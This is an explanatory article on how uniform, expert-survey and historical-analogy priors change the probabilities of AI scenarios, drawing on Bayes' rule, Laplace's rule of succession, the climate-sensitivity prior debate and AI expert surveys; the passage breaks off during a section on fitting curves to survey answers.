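# How the choice of prior changes the probabilities of AI scenarios: uniform, expert-survey and historical-analogy priors compared

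## What a scenario model is and what its prior does

Forecasters often describe the future of artificial intelligence (AI) as a short list of mutually exclusive scenarios, each describing how AI might develop by a stated date. For example, one scenario might be that by the end of 2030 AI systems will do most of the work of AI research, another that they will only assist human researchers, and a third that progress will have stalled. A scenario model is a set of scenarios with a probability attached to each, often along with forecasts of what would follow.

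The prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to the scenarios before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the set they give afterwards. Forecasters can set the prior by giving every scenario the same probability, asking experts, or looking at how often comparable things happened in the past. The choice can change the final probability of a scenario several-fold.

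### The parts of a scenario model

A partition is a division of the possible futures into scenarios, exactly one of which must come true. The probabilities of these scenarios must meet the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*: none is negative, they sum to 1, and the probability of any broader claim is the sum over the scenarios in which it is true. Someone whose probabilities break these rules can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose money. For example, someone who gives 75% to a claim and 30% to its opposite should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses $5 either way.

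A partition can exist without a prior. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025) from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and reworked these with outside experts. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each path seriously.

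The team left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It granted that such futures are not unlikely, but excluded them because misuse matters more for policy. A prior added later to the remaining scenarios would therefore need an extra "none of these" scenario to hold the missing probability.

Most readers of a scenario model care about outcomes such as deaths, jobs or wars. A conditional forecast predicts such an outcome assuming that a given scenario happens. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports many conditional forecasts from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, of 272 AI experts in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, such as over a million deaths, by 2030. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they judged five risks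 that likely.

To get one overall probability from figures like these, a forecaster multiplies each conditional forecast by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance in one scenario and a 5% chance in the only other. If the more dangerous scenario has a probability of 20%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%. If that scenario's probability is 60% instead, the overall chance is 20%, even though the conditional forecasts are the same.

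A conditional forecast is weaker than a causal one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of the method. Experts may expect less harm in a world with an AI treaty partly because governments that sign treaties were already cooperating. Their forecast can therefore be right and still overstate how much a treaty would reduce harm.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

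The rule for getting from prior to posterior is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI systems will do most of the work of AI research by the end of 2030. A laboratory then announces that its system has finished a several-week research project without help. The forecaster thinks such an announcement is 60% probable if the claim is true and 20% probable if it is false, so the Bayes factor is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which raises the probability to 3/7, or about 43%.

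A colleague who interprets the announcement in exactly the same way but started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, ends at 3 to 19, about 14%. The first forecaster's odds were 4.75 times the colleague's before the announcement and still are after it, because the same factor multiplied both. Evidence they interpret the same way never changes that ratio, but enough of it can make the difference unimportant. With a combined Bayes factor of 1,000, the two would be at 99.6% and 98.1%. Prior sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone replaces its prior with another defensible one. Here it is large after the announcement alone and tiny with a combined Bayes factor of 1,000.

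The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) concludes that people who agree on how strongly each hypothesis predicts the evidence can trace any remaining disagreement to their priors.

With more than two scenarios, the rule holds for every pair. The forecaster multiplies each scenario's prior by the probability of the evidence under that scenario, then divides each product by the total so that the results sum to 1. A scenario that has a prior of zero stays at zero, including any scenario left out of the partition.

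### Three kinds of prior

A uniform prior gives equal probability to every scenario, or to every value of a quantity. If there are three scenarios, each gets a third. If an event must happen within the next 50 years, each year gets 2%. This prior is based on the principle of indifference, under which a forecaster spreads probability evenly unless there is a reason not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "objective" Bayesians want some norm of this sort, while "subjective" Bayesians allow any prior that is internally coherent.

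An expert-survey prior comes from the probabilities that surveyed experts state, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on three scenarios of AI progress. Expert elicitation is a careful, structured procedure for collecting these probabilities. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways to do this. An interviewer can ask how probable it is that a quantity falls below some value, ask for the value it is equally likely to fall above or below, or offer bets and infer the probability from the expert's choices. The analyst then has to derive a whole distribution from a few such answers, which Oakley's *Expert elicitation* counts among the main challenges of elicitation. If there are several experts, the analyst must also combine their distributions into one, which is called pooling.

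A historical-analogy prior is based on how often, or how fast, comparable events happened in the past. The set of past cases used is called the reference class. If 3 of 30 earlier technologies judged comparable had reached some milestone within 20 years, the prior probability of AI reaching an equivalent milestone within 20 years would be 10%. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" use a more elaborate version of this idea to estimate when AI might match human abilities in general. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains them with diagrams.

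### Scenarios, dates and inputs

A prior can also assign probabilities to the date of an event rather than directly to scenarios. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Scenario probabilities follow from such a distribution, so the scenario "coding automated by mid-2032" gets 50%. But the full distribution can't be recovered from that scenario's probability without further assumptions, because a 50% chance of automation by mid-2032 is compatible with many different probabilities for automation by 2028 or 2060.

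A forecaster can instead put the prior on the inputs of a model that calculates the date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has inputs such as how much automated coding speeds up research and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The group set some of them from data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every input from its distribution, calculates the date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates, which is the forecast.

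With Lifland's inputs, the simulation gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that the model leaves out. The probability of "automation this decade" therefore depends on guesses about inputs, a judgement about dates and when the decade happens to end.

### Few outcomes to learn from

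In most applied statistics, the prior matters less as data accumulate. A hospital that has treated thousands of patients with a drug hardly needs to know what its doctors expected beforehand. Falconer and colleagues point out that the prior still matters a lot when data are scarce, and their example of a company's new security system is close to the situation in AI. The company wants to know the probability that the system will fail, but it has no failures to count because it is trying to prevent them. A single breach would probably change the estimate only slightly. The company would then repair the system, so the old prior would no longer describe it.

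AI scenarios mostly concern events that have never happened, so there are no past transitions to advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to check anyone's calibration.

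Forecasters have plenty of indirect evidence, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and the computing power that goes into new models, but it is hard to turn into a Bayes factor. In the encyclopedia's mortality example, according to death counts, being 75 or older was about ten times as common among Americans who died in 2000 as among those who survived the year. No such counts exist for how often a given jump in benchmark scores comes before the automation of research. The forecaster therefore has to judge the Bayes factor as well as the prior, and two people can differ on both.

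Forecasters do still revise their estimates in response to evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the group's model, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update moved the dates only slightly earlier, and the group intends to keep revising them regularly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected further revisions that several forecasters made after a report from the evaluation group METR, and complained that many of them were months late.

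Many published scenario models have no such second step. O'Hagan (2018) notes that distributions elicited from experts can serve as priors in a Bayesian analysis or be used in decision-making. Scenario studies often use them only for decision-making. Researchers collect the probabilities once, publish them, and never update them with later data. The prior is then also the output, so any error in it reaches the reader uncorrected.

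### Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's expert-rated scenarios

A study from the US National Intelligence University shows that a survey can support a detailed scenario model and still produce a result far from a usable prior. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including the timeline, the speed of the transition, the type of actor that reaches high-level AI first and the strength of international governance. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, 47 in all by their count. They asked how likely each condition was and how it would affect society and security if it occurred.

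They sought respondents from university groups working on AI risk, safety teams at AI companies, machine-learning researchers, risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and people from alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. Respondents also reported their expertise. Ratings from those with only basic knowledge varied widely, while ratings from the more expert were closer to the mean.

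The conditions with the highest average likelihood were that the United States or Europe would develop advanced AI first (0.78), that aligning systems with human goals would remain a serious problem (0.74) and that system failures would be the dominant risk (0.74). A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it in minutes to days, had a likelihood score of 0.45 and the highest impact score, 0.88.

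These averages do not sum to 1, as the probabilities of a set of scenarios should. For the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, they were 0.42 for less than 20 years, 0.66 for 20 to 40 years and 0.43 for more than 40, a total of 1.51. Kilian and colleagues had told respondents to rate each condition independently, and some conditions overlap because the survey defined the first period as before 2040 and the next as 2035 to 2070. Dividing each figure by 1.51 would make them sum to 1, giving 28%, 44% and 28%, but we don't know whether the respondents would have accepted those numbers.

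The researchers then combined the ratings in a way that made them even less like probabilities. The 14 dimensions allow 15,116,544 complete combinations, too many to examine, so the researchers scored pairs of conditions by averaging their ratings. Human-level general AI (0.51) and a transition driven by competition (0.55) together received a likelihood of 0.53. But the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of the less likely one, which here is 0.51. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.28.

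A clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar scores, then sorted 1,120 such pairs into four groups, and the researchers wrote a future around each:

| Future | Main features | Arrival of advanced AI | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow progress, widely available systems, inward-looking states | After about 2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | Competition among blocs, powerful technology companies | About 2042 to 2062 | Among the more plausible |
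| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many interacting AI agents spread across networks | About 2042 to 2062 | Somewhat to very likely |
| Emergence | Fast takeoff in a secretive arms race outside the West | Before 2042 | Somewhat unlikely, very high impact |

The study produces four stories with verbal grades. Kilian and colleagues say they did not set out to predict any particular path. The study was meant to show what experts worried about, and it does this well. To use it as a prior, someone would have to make the categories mutually exclusive and ask the experts again for probabilities that sum to 1.

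They would also have to bring it up to date. Kilian and colleagues posted their first version on 6 November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and published the study in the journal *Futures* in August 2023. The people who gave the ratings had not yet seen ChatGPT, and the method has no step for revising the ratings.

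## Uniform priors: equal probability, and equal over what

The principle of indifference behind uniform priors works well for dice because the six faces are physically alike and everyone agrees that there are six. With AI, somebody has to list the scenarios first, and two sensible people can write different lists.

A uniform prior still has appeal because anyone can check it in a few seconds, and nobody has to decide which experts to trust or which historical cases to count. In a group where some members expect AI to transform the economy within five years and others expect the boom to collapse, equal probabilities may be the only starting point that favours neither side. They also allow evidence to raise the probability of any listed scenario, and if the list is short, one strong observation can make any of them the most probable.

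### Equal over which scenarios

Suppose the list contains slow, moderate and rapid progress, so a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/3. A colleague then splits slow progress into two scenarios, one caused by technical obstacles and the other by regulation. Rapid progress now gets 1/4 and slow progress as a whole gets 1/2, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

The difference between the two lists remains after updating on the same evidence. If an observation is three times as probable under rapid progress as under each alternative, someone using the first list ends up with a 60% probability of rapid progress, and someone using the second ends up with 50%.

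The gap grows when forecasters build scenarios from yes-or-no hypotheses. Six hypotheses allow 64 combinations, so a uniform prior gives each combination a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%. If "rapid progress" means that all six are true, it starts at 1.6%, and the same observation raises it only to 4.5%.

Giving all 64 combinations equal probability also makes the six hypotheses independent. Each one is 50% likely, and stays at 50% even if the other five turn out to be true. This is a strong assumption. Most people who learned that AI systems could do nearly all AI research would raise their probability of rapid economic growth, but under this prior it would stay at 50%. The prior also favours mixed futures. Exactly three of the six hypotheses are true in 20 of the 64 combinations (31%), while all six are true or all six are false in only two (3%).

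The choice of which outcomes to treat as equally likely can greatly change the probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations' nine questions produce 512 raw combinations, and a uniform prior over these gives each one 0.2%. A uniform prior over the roughly ten storylines the team finally wrote gives each one about 10%.

The probabilities from a uniform prior depend on how the outcomes are divided, even when one division seems natural. Giving equal probability to "humanity survives" and "humanity goes extinct" makes the probability of extinction 50%. Giving equal probability to every possible number of survivors, from none to eight billion, makes it about one in eight billion.

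A careful forecaster can justify a uniform prior by drawing the boundaries so that the scenarios look about equally likely. This is a reasonable way to work, but the prior is then no longer neutral, because the equal probabilities reflect an earlier judgement about likelihood. Readers will find it harder to see where that judgement was made.

All of this follows from arithmetic and would affect even a perfectly consistent reasoner. Psychologists have found a separate effect in surveys, where the way a question divides the possibilities influences people's answers.

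### Equal over which quantity

Forecasters who put a uniform prior on a date or an input, rather than on a list of scenarios, must choose which quantity to spread probability evenly over. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI reaches some milestone within ten years, but claims to know nothing about when it will. The table shows four ways to express that ignorance as a prior, using illustrative figures for computing power.

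| Uniform over | Further assumption | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Year of arrival | The milestone arrives within 50 years | 20% |
| Logarithm of the computing power needed | The need is between 1 and 10 billion times today's largest training run, and the largest run grows 100,000-fold in ten years | 50% |
| Computing power needed | The same | 0.001% |
| Annual chance of success | The chance is constant but unknown, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 91% |

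The second and third rows differ only in whether the prior is uniform in the amount or in its logarithm. Going from one to ten billion takes ten successive multiplications by ten. A prior uniform in the logarithm gives each of these steps a probability of 10%, and growth over the decade covers five of them. A prior uniform in the amount puts 90% of the probability on the last step, which contains 90% of the numbers.

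For a quantity this uncertain, a uniform prior on the logarithm is usually closer to what people mean when they say they have no idea. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson similarly measures research effort and computing power in percentage increases because he is deeply uncertain about the order of magnitude of effort required. But choosing the logarithm takes a judgement about the subject, which indifference was supposed to make unnecessary.

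A weakness specific to the first row is that a uniform prior over years depends on the final year chosen. Moving that year from 50 years away to 100 cuts the chance for the next decade from 20% to 10%.

*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014), a proposal for reporting statistical results, says the prior matters most for quantities that could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. It recommends showing the result under both a uniform and a log-uniform prior. It also warns that if a conclusion depends strongly on the prior, avoiding Bayesian methods and leaving the prior unstated does not remove that dependence.

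In 2005 the climate scientist David Frame and colleagues proposed the convention of always putting a uniform prior on the quantity being estimated. Annan and Hargreaves show in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* that this leads to contradictions. Suppose an instrument measures a quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. With a uniform prior on X, the chance that X exceeds 3 is 2.3%. With a uniform prior on X⁴, the chance that X⁴ exceeds 81 is 7.8%. These are the same event, since 3⁴ is 81. Anyone who holds both beliefs can be led into bets that are certain to lose money, like the ticket buyer who gave 75% to a claim and 30% to its opposite.

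### Bertrand's paradox and the search for a neutral prior

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic version of this difficulty in 1889. He asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. If "at random" means choosing two points on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If it means choosing a point along a radius and drawing the chord at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2. If it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

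The physicist E. T. Jaynes advocated two replies. The first is the principle of maximum entropy, under which a forecaster picks the most spread-out distribution compatible with what they know. This is useful when they know something definite, such as an average. When they know only a list of scenarios, the most spread-out distribution is the uniform one, so rapid progress still gets 1/3 or 1/4. For a continuous quantity, they must first decide what counts as evenly spread.

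Jaynes's other reply uses invariance. Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if someone enlarges the circle or shifts it slightly. Only the answer 1/2 meets this condition. This solves the problem for chords because geometry supplies the symmetries. A list of AI scenarios has no comparable symmetry, since no operation turns slow progress into rapid progress and leaves the problem unchanged.

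Jeffreys' prior avoids the contradiction between X and X⁴. An analyst calculates it from how sharply the planned measurement would distinguish neighbouring values of the quantity, and gets the same beliefs whichever version of the quantity they use. However, the prior depends on the measurement, so it can differ between two instruments measuring the same quantity.

Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, object on more practical grounds that Jeffreys' prior gives zero probability to events about which the observations are uninformative, and that being unable to observe something is a poor reason to rule it out. This would be a serious defect for AI, because current data are often least informative about the scenarios that worry people most. The statistician Andrew Gelman put it more bluntly in *Use of Jeffreys prior in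 estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), saying he sees no reason to think Jeffreys' prior is a good idea in any particular example. He considers a prior a model of the world, which a researcher has to defend like any other part of the model.

### Laplace's rule of succession

AI forecasters have long used an application of the uniform prior that comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He calculated that someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days should assign a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) to it rising tomorrow. Davidson applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

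Assume that researchers have the same unknown chance p of building AGI in every year, and give p a uniform prior between 0 and 1. For a known p, the probability of n failed years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p, with equal weight on each, gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the probability of n + m failed years in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability that m more years fail after n already have, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The probability of success within those m years is whatever is left:

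P(success within m years) = m/(1 + n + m)

For a single year this is 1/(n + 2). The forecaster might as well have seen two extra years before the real ones began, one successful and one failed. Statisticians call these virtual observations, and changing their number generalises the rule. With one virtual success and b virtual failures, the chance of success next year is one success out of all the observations, real and virtual, or 1/(1 + b + n). The chance of failure is therefore (b + n)/(b + n + 1). Multiplying m such fractions together, with n rising by one each year, cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, and leaves

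P(success within m years) = m/(b + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case b = 1. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 64 years without AGI by 2020. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 16/(1 + 64 + 16) = 16/81, or about 20%.

That sensible-looking number comes from an absurd starting point. With n = 0 and m = 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of AGI in the very first year of research. The chance within the first ten years is 10/11, or 91%. This happens because, as in the survival example, a forecaster who knows nothing treats "researchers build AGI this year" and "they do not" as equally likely. That ignores the fact that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

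The early predictions also depend on the length of each period. With two-year periods instead of years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and with months it is 99%. The forecast for 2036 is much steadier (it is 20% with months as well), because by 2020 the real failures far outnumber the virtual ones. But the starting assumption still affects that forecast. In the general formula, b is the number of years within which the forecaster originally gave even odds of success. Someone who in 1956 thought AGI as likely as not within a century has b = 100, and after the same 64 failures, their forecast for 2036 is 16/180, or 9%. Laplace's forecaster gets more than twice as much, entirely because they started with even odds of success within a year, which nobody would defend. Davidson replaces those odds with a first-year chance based on historical cases.

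The result also depends on the start date, the definition of an attempt and the prior over p. Keeping the 50% first-year chance, Davidson finds a 7% chance by 2036 when counting from the start of the industrial revolution in 1800, and 43% when counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. Other definitions of an attempt, such as a year of work by one researcher, give between 14% and 71%. Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, gives 11% by 2036 but still an 82% chance of success in the first decade.

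Each failed year lowers the estimate. A forecaster who repeats Laplace's calculation in 2026, after 70 failed years, gets a probability of 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years. The only new data in the calculation are six more failures, although those six years include the arrival of ChatGPT and everything after it. Davidson acknowledges this limitation and grants that for some people the excluded evidence, on how close AI is to the goal and how quickly it is approaching, is the most important there is.

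### Climate sensitivity as a precedent

Climate scientists have argued for two decades about using uniform priors to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Scientists cannot yet observe it directly, so they infer it from satellite readings, the warming since the nineteenth century and the temperatures of the last ice age. In 1979 a study group chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney judged that it was unlikely to lie outside 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Many later studies started from a uniform prior, which researchers sometimes described as "ignorant", and most of the estimates published in the early 2000s gave more than a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C.

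Annan and Hargreaves calculated what such priors imply before any data come in. A uniform prior from 0 to 20 °C gives a 70% chance that sensitivity is above 6 °C and a 50% chance that it is above 10 °C. A uniform prior from 0 to 10 °C still gives a 40% chance that it is above 6 °C, and makes the true value more than twice as likely to lie outside Charney's range as inside it. Scientists had not thought such high values this likely. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated about 5 °C in 1896, and every later model-based estimate was clearly lower.

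The data here can't correct a bad prior. Satellite data constrain the climate's feedback, roughly the extra heat that the Earth sends into space for each degree of warming. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to feedback, so sensitivities of 10 °C and 20 °C correspond to feedbacks that are both small and hard to tell apart. The data therefore barely change the high end of the prior, and the result depends heavily on where the researcher cuts the prior off. Annan and Hargreaves ran the same satellite data through uniform priors ending at 10, 20 and 50 °C and got very different upper limits for sensitivity.

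They then replaced the uniform prior with one that other researchers had derived from a survey of climate experts in the 1990s. With the satellite data, the 5th–95th percentile range was 1.2–3.6 °C. To test whether this result depended on the experts' confidence, they tried a prior with deliberately exaggerated tails, which gave a 15% probability to sensitivities above 6 °C and 5% to those above 10 °C. The range widened only to 1.3–4.2 °C. They also checked that this second prior would still allow high estimates if the data supported them. With invented data pointing to about 9 °C, the range moved up to 6.4–14.3 °C.

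This is good evidence against the wide uniform prior. The last check is the most persuasive, since it counters the suspicion that a moderate prior guarantees a moderate result. Annan writes in *uniform prior dead at last* (2009) that journals rejected several manuscripts with essentially the same content before *Climatic Change* accepted one. He also calls the accepted paper's long-tailed prior "fairly pathological and hard to recommend", because in some economic models it makes the expected damage from any emission infinite. He and Hargreaves had no simple alternative and did not believe one existed.

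Annan and Hargreaves make the cleanest comparison in their 2020 paper. They analysed three kinds of evidence, each with three priors: uniform in sensitivity up to 10 °C, uniform in feedback, and a long-tailed "half-Cauchy" prior that gives a 50% chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C. The table gives the resulting 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges in °C.

| Evidence | Uniform in sensitivity | Uniform in feedback | Half-Cauchy |
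|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |
| Warming since the nineteenth century | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
| Year-to-year satellite record | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |

Both uniform priors represent ignorance equally well, yet with the warming record the upper limit is 6.3 °C under one and 3.1 °C under the other. The median moves much less, from 2.1 to 1.5 °C. The choice of prior therefore matters more for worst-case planning than for a best guess, and much of the interest in AI scenarios is in worst cases.

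A researcher can also use a uniform prior without noticing. Annan and Hargreaves imagine timing a stone as it falls from a man's head height, with a stopwatch accurate to about a quarter of a second. The reading is 0.60 seconds. Treating the reading and its error as a probability distribution for the true time implies a 16% chance that the man is under 60 centimetres tall. The mistake is ignoring what everybody knows about men's heights, which amounts to using a uniform prior over fall times. Anyone who extends a trend in AI benchmark scores and reads the error bars as probabilities does the same thing.

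The climate researcher Nic Lewis disputed this view of priors in the comments under Annan's post *Yet more on uniform priors and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2013). He argued that a non-informative prior is a weighting that reflects how much the data can reveal at each value of the unknown, not a belief. Annan replied that Bayes' rule requires a probability distribution, and that a uniform one from 0 to 20 puts 70% of the probability above 6 whatever it is called. Lewis's view has a respectable tradition in statistics behind it, but it does not support the uniform prior. He agreed that the uniform prior had pushed the estimates far too high in this case, and for studies of this type he favoured a prior that falls steeply as climate sensitivity rises.

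Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, rejected both the replacement for the uniform prior and any Bayesian probability, because she thinks scientists know too little and their models are too inadequate to justify one. She prefers methods such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives a claim a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. Annan and Hargreaves agree with her that no prior can represent complete ignorance, but they try several reasonable priors and check whether the result changes. This is less drastic than giving up the estimate, and it was informative for the satellite data.

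### Scientists who start from different priors

In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (*Earth System Dynamics*, 2025), Marvel and Webb assume that scientists will hold different priors and examine the consequences. They first warn about using uniform priors on more than one unknown. To learn from the last ice age, a researcher needs to know the climate feedback and how much it differs between a cold climate and a warm one. With uniform priors on both, the ice-age data leave considerable probability on combinations so extreme that extra carbon dioxide would cool the planet. A modest prior on the second unknown, drawn from the published literature, removes most of that probability. The warning applies even more strongly to models of AI progress, which often have a dozen uncertain inputs.

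Marvel and Webb then update the priors of three hypothetical experts using evidence that a large group of climate scientists assembled in 2020. Experts A and B disagree at first about the strength of the feedback, and A allows for an unstable climate. After updating, they agree almost exactly. Expert C is nearly certain of a very strong damping feedback, equivalent to a sensitivity of about 1.3 °C, and the same evidence hardly changes C's view. C's prior differs from the others more in its narrowness than in its location. When Marvel and Webb give A's and C's priors equal weight and update the combination, the result is close to A's, because the evidence was so improbable under C's prior.

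The three experts are hypothetical, so they show how the mathematics works but not how many real scientists resemble C. The conditions also favour convergence between A and B, because they share the same evidence and the same model for interpreting it. AI forecasters seldom share either, so two who start as far apart as A and B may stay apart for a long time, even if neither is as stubborn as C.

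## Priors taken from expert surveys

An expert survey adds what people who work on AI know about it, which a uniform prior leaves out. When a survey reports that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047, that date is closer to a calculation than a measurement, though a forecaster may treat it as a measurement. The survey's organisers chose whom to ask and how to word the questions, drew a curve through each person's answers, and combined the curves into one. Some of these choices hardly affect the date, while others move it by decades.

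### Who answers

The date of 2047 comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research. The same team's 2022 survey had 738 respondents from only two of those venues. Researchers from the four added venues held similar views to the rest, and most groups replied at similar rates, so there is little sign that the choice to reply distorted the results. However, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

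Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A modeller could instead ask superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By the end, the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. A modeller's prior for that outcome would therefore be about eight times higher if it came from the AI experts.

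*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded good arguments. The experts lowered their estimate from 6%, but the superforecasters also lowered theirs, from 0.5%.

It's also unclear whom the tournament's experts represented. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months on an unusual project might be more open than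 their colleagues to unusual ideas about extinction. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that the "AI experts" in such results are typical AI researchers.

### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% in each round of the survey.

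| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey's dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in the earlier rounds as well. This is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers don't know why the gap exists. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Working through these examples may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science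 would continue without major disruption.

The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 15 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for labour moved by 48 years over the same period. A scenario model's prior based on the 2022 survey would have been badly outdated as a description of what experts thought within a little over a year.

The organisers also asked for answers in two different forms. Half of the respondents gave the number of years after which they thought a milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have been reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the answers imply a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second.

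The prior taken from an expert survey can depend on how the question was worded. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and includes the original answers, without any curve fitting. Respondents who were asked when machines would be 50% likely to outperform humans at every task gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked how likely this was within 20 years gave a median of 30%. The scenario "machines outperform humans at every task by 2043" could therefore start at 50% or 30%, with the same population of experts and the same definition of the milestone. Grace and colleagues sensibly combine both groups, but the combined figure averages two sets of answers that disagree.

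A reader who wants a single forecast also has to choose between the question about tasks and the one about occupations, and most choose tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski prefers to weight the two questions equally and, with a different way of combining the answers, gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Equal weighting treats the gap between the answers as an effect of wording, which would be a mistake if respondents understood the two questions to be about different things.

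### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

Each respondent gives only three points, such as 10% within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 150. To combine answers given in different forms, the analyst needs a probability for every year, so they fit a curve to the points. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. It has only two parameters, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three.

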